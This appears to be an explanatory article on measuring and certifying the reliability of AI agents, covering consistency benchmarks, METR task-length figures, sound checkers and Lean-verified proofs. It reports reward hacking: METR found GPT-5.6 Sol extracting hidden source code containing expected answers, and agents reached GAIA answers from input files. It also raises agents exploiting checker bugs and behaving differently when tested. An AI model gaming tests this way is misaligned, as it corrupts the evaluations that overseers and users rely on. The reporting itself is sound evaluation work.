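| Most accurate | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.90 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases while reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Newer models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The researchers suggest that larger models can approach a task in more ways, so their runs vary more.

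The most accurate agent has a discrimination score of 0.54, close to the 0.5 that random confidence levels would score. Letting it decline tasks when its confidence is low would therefore do little to make it more reliable, because a confidence threshold would discard nearly equal proportions of its good and bad work.

### Objections to the study

One objection to the study is that better models will make its measure of consistency redundant, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues reply that current agents are far from perfect, and that agents with equal accuracy can behave differently. The results for the two mid-range agents in the table support both points. Each succeeded about half the time, but their outcome consistency scores were 0.67 and 0.55.

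Consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that offers the same ideas every time is of little use. The researchers accept this and suggest that users weight the metrics to suit the task. They also distinguish between assistants, whose work a person reviews, and agents that act alone. A coding assistant that fails unpredictably 10% of the time may still be worth having, but few companies would let an equally unreliable agent issue refunds unattended.

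The claim that reliability barely improved depends partly on how improvement is measured. The failure rate was 83.3% for the least accurate agent and 20.0% for the most accurate, a reduction of about three quarters. The rise in overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.85 looks small, but it cut the shortfall from a perfect score by about half. Weak agents also start with a high score, because the outcome metric gives them credit for failing consistently.

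Some of the tests were also too easy to separate the models. The researchers made 20% of tool calls fail at first, but their published procedure retries each failed call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, so only about 2% of calls fail permanently. This may explain why 12 of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 for robustness to faults.

The researchers acknowledge other limits. They used two benchmarks, with one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each, and had an older language model judge safety violations. With only 26 τ-bench tasks, a different result on one task changes accuracy by almost four percentage points. Where possible, the researchers also minimized randomness in the models' word choice, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than the scores suggest.

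The preprint also used a mistaken formula for outcome consistency. It gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results, so a four-to-one split scored the same as a three-to-two split. Four readers pointed this out, and the final version uses a corrected formula. The researchers also found that agents could get GAIA's answers, for instance from an input file or from online copies of the benchmark, and blocked these routes before the final tests.

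### Small changes in the instructions

Rabanser and colleagues found that models coped well with technical faults but differed widely in how they handled reworded instructions. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this more strictly in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*. They built a group of ten related prompts for each of the 541 prompts in IFEval, which have requirements that a program can check, such as "at least 400 words". A model passes a group only if it satisfies all ten.

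GPT-5 was the most reliable of the 46 models. It passed 95.9% of the original prompts and about 78% of the groups, a relative drop of 18.3%. The relative drop was 54.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, and 61.8% for the very small Qwen3-0.6B. The ranking also changed, with Google's Gemma-3-27B placing 17th on the original prompts and seventh on the groups.

GPT-5's result is better than it looks. If it had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each prompt, it would pass all ten only about 66% of the time. Its failures must therefore be concentrated in certain groups of prompts, unless the new prompts were easier than the originals.

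Besides rewordings, the groups include prompts that add an instruction or change the requirement itself, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words", which is harder to satisfy. The test is therefore broader than the rewording consistency that Bastounis and colleagues define. Still, some of the changes that caused failures were trivial. In a pilot test with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, raising a limit from "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make many responses fail, although any response that met the old limit would also have met the new one.

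### Longer tasks and more kinds of work

While consistency improved slowly, the range of tasks that agents can complete at least some of the time grew quickly. METR measures this range by task length, the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. It fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to task length, then reports the lengths at which the predicted chance is 50% and 80%. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the figures in METR's data file as of October 2026. The last column divides the 50% length by the 80% length.

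| Model | Release | 50% success | 80% success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

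To succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, an agent therefore needs tasks that are four to ten times shorter. METR doesn't publish a task length for 99% success, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. As a rough estimate, if the success curve depends on the logarithm of task length and keeps its shape at high success rates, Mythos Preview would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person no more than three or four minutes.

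All these figures are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55.1 hours at 50% success and from 1.6 to 6.7 hours at 80%, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 at 80% success was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR has since enlarged its set of tasks and corrected an error in its calculations, and the estimate is now 49 minutes.

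Cheating makes the newest models even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often exploited flaws in the tests, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its 50% length was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

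The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. It gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reported a score of 2.5% for the best agent. Just over a year later, in November 2026, Anthropic announced a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice its figures for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional standard on most projects, and the score doesn't show whether an agent that completed a project once would complete it again.

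### Whether reliability has improved on the same tasks

New models attempt harder tasks, so an agent may fail as often as its predecessor even if it is much better at the predecessor's tasks. Comparing the two fairly requires testing both on the same tasks.

METR's figures suggest a clear improvement on that basis. Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% chance of success on tasks that take a person 49 minutes. Under the same assumption about the curve's shape, Mythos Preview would succeed on about 92% of them, so it would fail less than half as often. Progress between the two models was uneven. Claude Opus 4.6 more than doubled the length of task that Opus 4.5 could complete half the time, but the length it could complete 80% of the time rose only from 49 to 70 minutes.

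The Princeton scores also look better when measured by how many tasks an agent passes every time. The most accurate agent passed 80.0% of its runs, with an outcome consistency of 0.85. These figures imply that it passed between about 60% and 75% of tasks in all five runs, depending on how its mixed results were split. The same calculation for the least accurate agent gives at most about 10%. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability barely improved, but this is compatible with a large rise in the number of tasks that users can count on an agent to complete.

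Toloka's results are less encouraging. GPT-5.5, the best of the 18 models, passed only 52% of tasks on all five attempts. For most of the models, the share of tasks passed on all five attempts was 11 to 23 percentage points lower than the share of single attempts that succeeded. De la Gueronniere also compared four pairs of older and newer models on the same tasks. The newer model passed all five attempts on 16% to 49% of the tasks that the older model had passed on some attempts but not others, and on only 1% to 7% of the tasks that the older model had failed every time.

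Toloka sells AI evaluations, so it has an interest in showing that public benchmarks miss such failures. Its tasks also depend heavily on company policies, and an agent that misreads a policy may misread it every time. But the comparison still matters to anyone replacing an agent with a newer one, because in all four pairs the newer model no longer reliably passed some tasks that the older one had passed every time. These were 0.6% to 2.0% of all tasks. In one pair, the newer model gained 14 tasks and lost 14.

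## Checking answers, and proving that a general system is reliable

Users can rely on an error-prone system if something catches its mistakes before they see them. Suppose the system proposes answers and a separate program, a checker, releases only the ones it accepts. A checker is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer. With a sound checker, every answer that reaches the user is right, however often the system itself is wrong. The system's mistakes still reduce its coverage, because the user gets no answer when the checker rejects the proposed one.

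The system can recover some of that coverage by attempting a problem many times. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of being right, 300 attempts have about a 95% chance of including a right answer for the checker to accept.

Repeated attempts are risky when the checker is only nearly sound. Suppose a system answers a problem correctly on 1% of attempts, and the checker accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. Each attempt then has a 1% chance of producing a right answer that passes and a 0.99% chance of producing a wrong one that passes, so about half of the answers that users receive on that problem would be wrong.

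A sound checker may also reject correct answers because the evidence for them is incomplete. In tests by Sultan and colleagues, a system that released only answers with accepted evidence would have withheld 59% of the answers in which GPT-5 correctly identified a program that could run forever.

Bastounis and colleagues prove that detecting a system's errors can be harder than solving the original problem. A checker can avoid this difficulty if the system has to supply evidence that is easy to check, such as a formal proof.

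### Mathematics that a computer checks

In a formal proof, every step follows the basic rules of logic exactly, so a computer can check it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes Lean, the programming language that mathematicians most often use for this. Its main library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems. People used to write formal proofs by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines.

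Between August and November 2026, AI systems produced much longer ones.

| Theorem | Earlier human proof | Formal proof in Lean | Source of the formal statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 129 pages | 13 million lines, written in 11 days | Mathlib |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 15,000 pages | 43.1 million lines, written in 24 days | An AI-generated library |
| Riemann hypothesis | None | 17 million lines | Mathlib |

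Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude formalized the theorem largely autonomously, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems on the way. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who was leading a separate effort to formalize the theorem, compiled the code and confirmed that it checks out. In his blog post *FLT* (Xena, 2026), he writes that compiling it on a machine with 96 processor cores took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib. He adds that mathematicians learned essentially nothing new about the theorem from the work, since they already trusted the proof. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that two months later, Anthropic formalized the theorem again with 1,000 agents,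 using an early version of Claude Fable 5.2.

The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, found 34 noteworthy places where the formal proof had to depart from the published record. The most substantial departure concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, found an issue in a published argument for the theorem and used a different argument. Checking the proof formally therefore exposed gaps in human work that experts had relied on for decades.

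For the Riemann hypothesis there was no earlier proof to rely on. The hypothesis, which has consequences for how prime numbers are distributed, says that every zero of a certain function has real part ½, apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Claude. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day, on four grounds:

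- The formal statement is the one in Mathlib, which experts had vetted.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several separately written proof checkers accepted the proof.

The first ground is stronger because Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described the statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* 16 months before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit Alpöge's argument.

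Checking was quick compared with a human review. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one independent checker, nanoda, checked the full proof in under 28 minutes. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, separately ran nanoda on the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the results depend on and found no errors. Rubinstein also confirmed a much shorter version, of 76,000 lines, that appeared on 25 November.

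None of these checks required anyone to understand the proof, so mathematicians knew that the theorem was true before they could explain why. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November, but it still took the central inequality from the Lean code and reduced it to thirteen hypotheses without proving them.

### What a proof checker does not cover

A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it cannot check whether the statement means what its writer intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles, but is false because it covers all of Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

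That mistake would come to light as soon as someone tried to prove the statement. A true statement that is weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. Of 290 results with code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. As the Xena post notes, OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem.

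A strict reader who accepted only the papers whose code states the main theorem would keep about 250 of the 722, or roughly a third. The authors have so far retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. The strict reader would have avoided those three papers, but would also have set aside more than 400 others, many of which may be correct.

Long definitions make a statement harder to verify. The claim in the Riemann proof fits in two files, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*, and the other 175,185 files only support it. The statement of the group classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. They include the definitions of the 26 sporadic groups, which belong to no infinite family. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully, and considers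 the proof's existence the best evidence that they are right. If a definition described the wrong group, the list would be incomplete and the theorem false. But if a definition were too broad, the proof might still succeed.

Intermediate results need the same care. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) used AI agents to compare parts of the proof with the papers it follows. The final statement is right, but some intermediate theorems are narrower than the published ones or use different definitions. Anyone reusing one should read its exact statement first.

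The checker can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that made Lean show a bogus short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. Results from separately written checkers are therefore an important part of the evidence.

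Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a spike in such bugs in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked. In response, Breitner built con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. That formal proof relies on the consistency of set theory, which few mathematicians doubt. Gödel's second theorem makes some outside assumption of this kind unavoidable.

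### Subjects without a sound checker

Most questions people ask have no formal statement to check. Historians cannot derive the causes of a war from axioms, and no program can confirm that a patient should have surgery. A forecast can be compared with what happens, but only after someone has had to decide whether to release it. In these subjects, developers have to use checks that let some errors through.

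Retrieval compares an answer with documents, for example by searching the web. It suits facts that someone has written down. Jung and Gonen found that searching helped commercial chatbots decline questions about invented names. But the documents may be wrong or out of date, and a system can misread them. A false story that many websites repeat will pass this check. For questions of judgement, a search may find respectable sources on both sides.

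Tests run a program on chosen inputs. They catch many mistakes, but a program that fails only on other inputs will pass. An agent may also find a way to pass without doing the work, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did when METR tested it. The tests may also be faulty, as OpenAI found when it audited part of SWE-bench Verified.

Checking whether answers agree requires no outside source, so it works for almost any subject, but it can miss a mistake that a model repeats. The two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues tried in 2026 let through about a third of the wrong answers from three of the four models. In Toloka's tests, when a GPT or Claude model passed an office task on some runs and failed it on others, it usually made the same mistake in every failed run.

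Developers can combine weak checks, but this helps only if the checks miss different errors. Two checks that each miss a third of wrong answers will together miss a ninth if their mistakes are independent. If both miss the same answers, the second check adds nothing. A web search and a second answer from the same model may share a mistake if both draw on the same misleading article.

### Certifying a whole system

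A checker approves one answer at a time. A developer might prefer a certificate that the system itself will do well on every task or never behave unsafely. Two papers from 2026 argue that no general procedure can issue such certificates.

In the first paper, *The Relativity of AGI*, published in January, Majumdar uses Rice's theorem to argue that no program can certify every agent that is generally intelligent (completeness) and never certify one that isn't (soundness). This would include a program that the agent runs on itself, so Majumdar calls plans for self-improvement "ill-posed" if they rely on an agent certifying its own generality. The argument applies only if there are infinitely many tasks or if agents have no fixed limit on their steps.

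*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, June 2026) reached a similar conclusion about alignment, which it treats as a property of what a program does on every input. Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that decides this for all programs. Real machines are finite, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can settle the question for one fixed finite system, but gives two reasons why this doesn't produce a general verifier. The search may be far too long, as it is for chess, a finite game with about 10^44 positions. And Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary formal property holds across all possible finite systems.

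These results have little bearing on whether someone can certify one particular system, because they concern procedures that must give the right verdict on any program, while a developer needs a proof about only one. Con-leche shows that such a proof is possible even for a useful program with infinitely many inputs. Its proof covers every file it could be given, without the need to check each one separately.

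A language model is much harder to certify for other reasons. Nobody can test every prompt, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 different prompts of 100 tokens. A proof would need an exact statement of what counts as a right answer to every prompt, and nobody has one for history or medical advice. Even if someone wrote one, people would have to check that it matched what they meant, as they do with the definitions behind a formal proof.

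Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no algorithm can always tell whether a self-modifying program's next update will preserve its safety status. The theorem assumes that each update depends only on what the program does, not on how it is written, and that the update rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

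This conclusion goes too far. Suppose "safe" means that a program always stops, and an update rule turns a program that prints 5 into one that prints 6, then into one that prints 7, and so on, but makes some other programs run forever. The rule can meet all the theorem's conditions, and the system that started by printing 5 keeps changing forever, yet it is easy to prove that every version of it stops. The theorem rules out a method that works for every starting program, but it doesn't rule out a proof about this one.

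The paper also argues that a second AI system supervising the first must be equally general to understand everything the first might do, so someone has to certify the supervisor too, and so on without end. But a supervisor that checks each answer doesn't need to predict everything the system might do. Nanoda is simple compared with the model that wrote the Riemann proof, but it could still check that proof.

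### Testing for a low failure rate

Gumbau Mezquita's last argument is that for any finite list of tests fixed in advance, there is a system that passes all of them and fails on every other input. The argument works because the developer knows the list when building the system. If a tester chose questions at random after the system was finished, it would almost certainly fail the first one.

Random testing can show that a system rarely fails, but not that it never fails. If a system fails on a share *p* of questions, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is below 5% when *p* is more than about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After *n* trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

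To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 questions, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 47,000 in total. Showing that a system meets aviation's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours would take three billion hours without such an error, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

A general system has to work in many fields, and a test of 30,000 questions spread evenly over 200 fields has only 150 in each. Even if the system makes no errors, the upper bound on its failure rate in any one field is about 2%. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 in every field takes 30,000 questions per field, or 6 million altogether. Even then, if the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000 everywhere, about 10 of the 200 fields would pass without a failure by chance. Keeping the chance of even one such false pass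 to 5% would take about 17 million questions.

The answers also have to be graded, and in mathematics a proof checker can do most of this. If a physician needed ten minutes to grade each medical answer, 30,000 answers would take 5,000 hours. An automated grader is faster, but if it misses half of all failures, it doubles the lowest failure rate that a test can rule out when no failures are found.

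Abstentions increase the number of questions a test needs. The bound on errors applies to the answers a system gives, so if a system declines half the time, the test needs about 60,000 questions to produce 30,000 answers. The tester should also report the system's coverage.

The trials must be independent and resemble actual use. Ten rewordings of one question are not ten independent trials if the system tends to pass or fail them together. The result applies only to the version tested, so an updated system must be tested again. The result would also be misleading if the system could detect the test and behave differently in ordinary use.

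The guarantee also no longer applies if the mix of questions changes. Suppose a system fails on 1 in 10,000 questions, and then a new kind of question, which it always gets wrong, comes to make up 0.1% of the total. Its failure rate rises to about 11 in 10,000. Majumdar shows that arbitrarily small shifts of this sort can disqualify an agent, but how much they matter depends on the standard. Changing 0.1% of the questions can raise the failure rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. A user who can accept errors on 1% of questions would hardly notice, but one who needs fewer than 1 error in 10,000 would have to test the system again.
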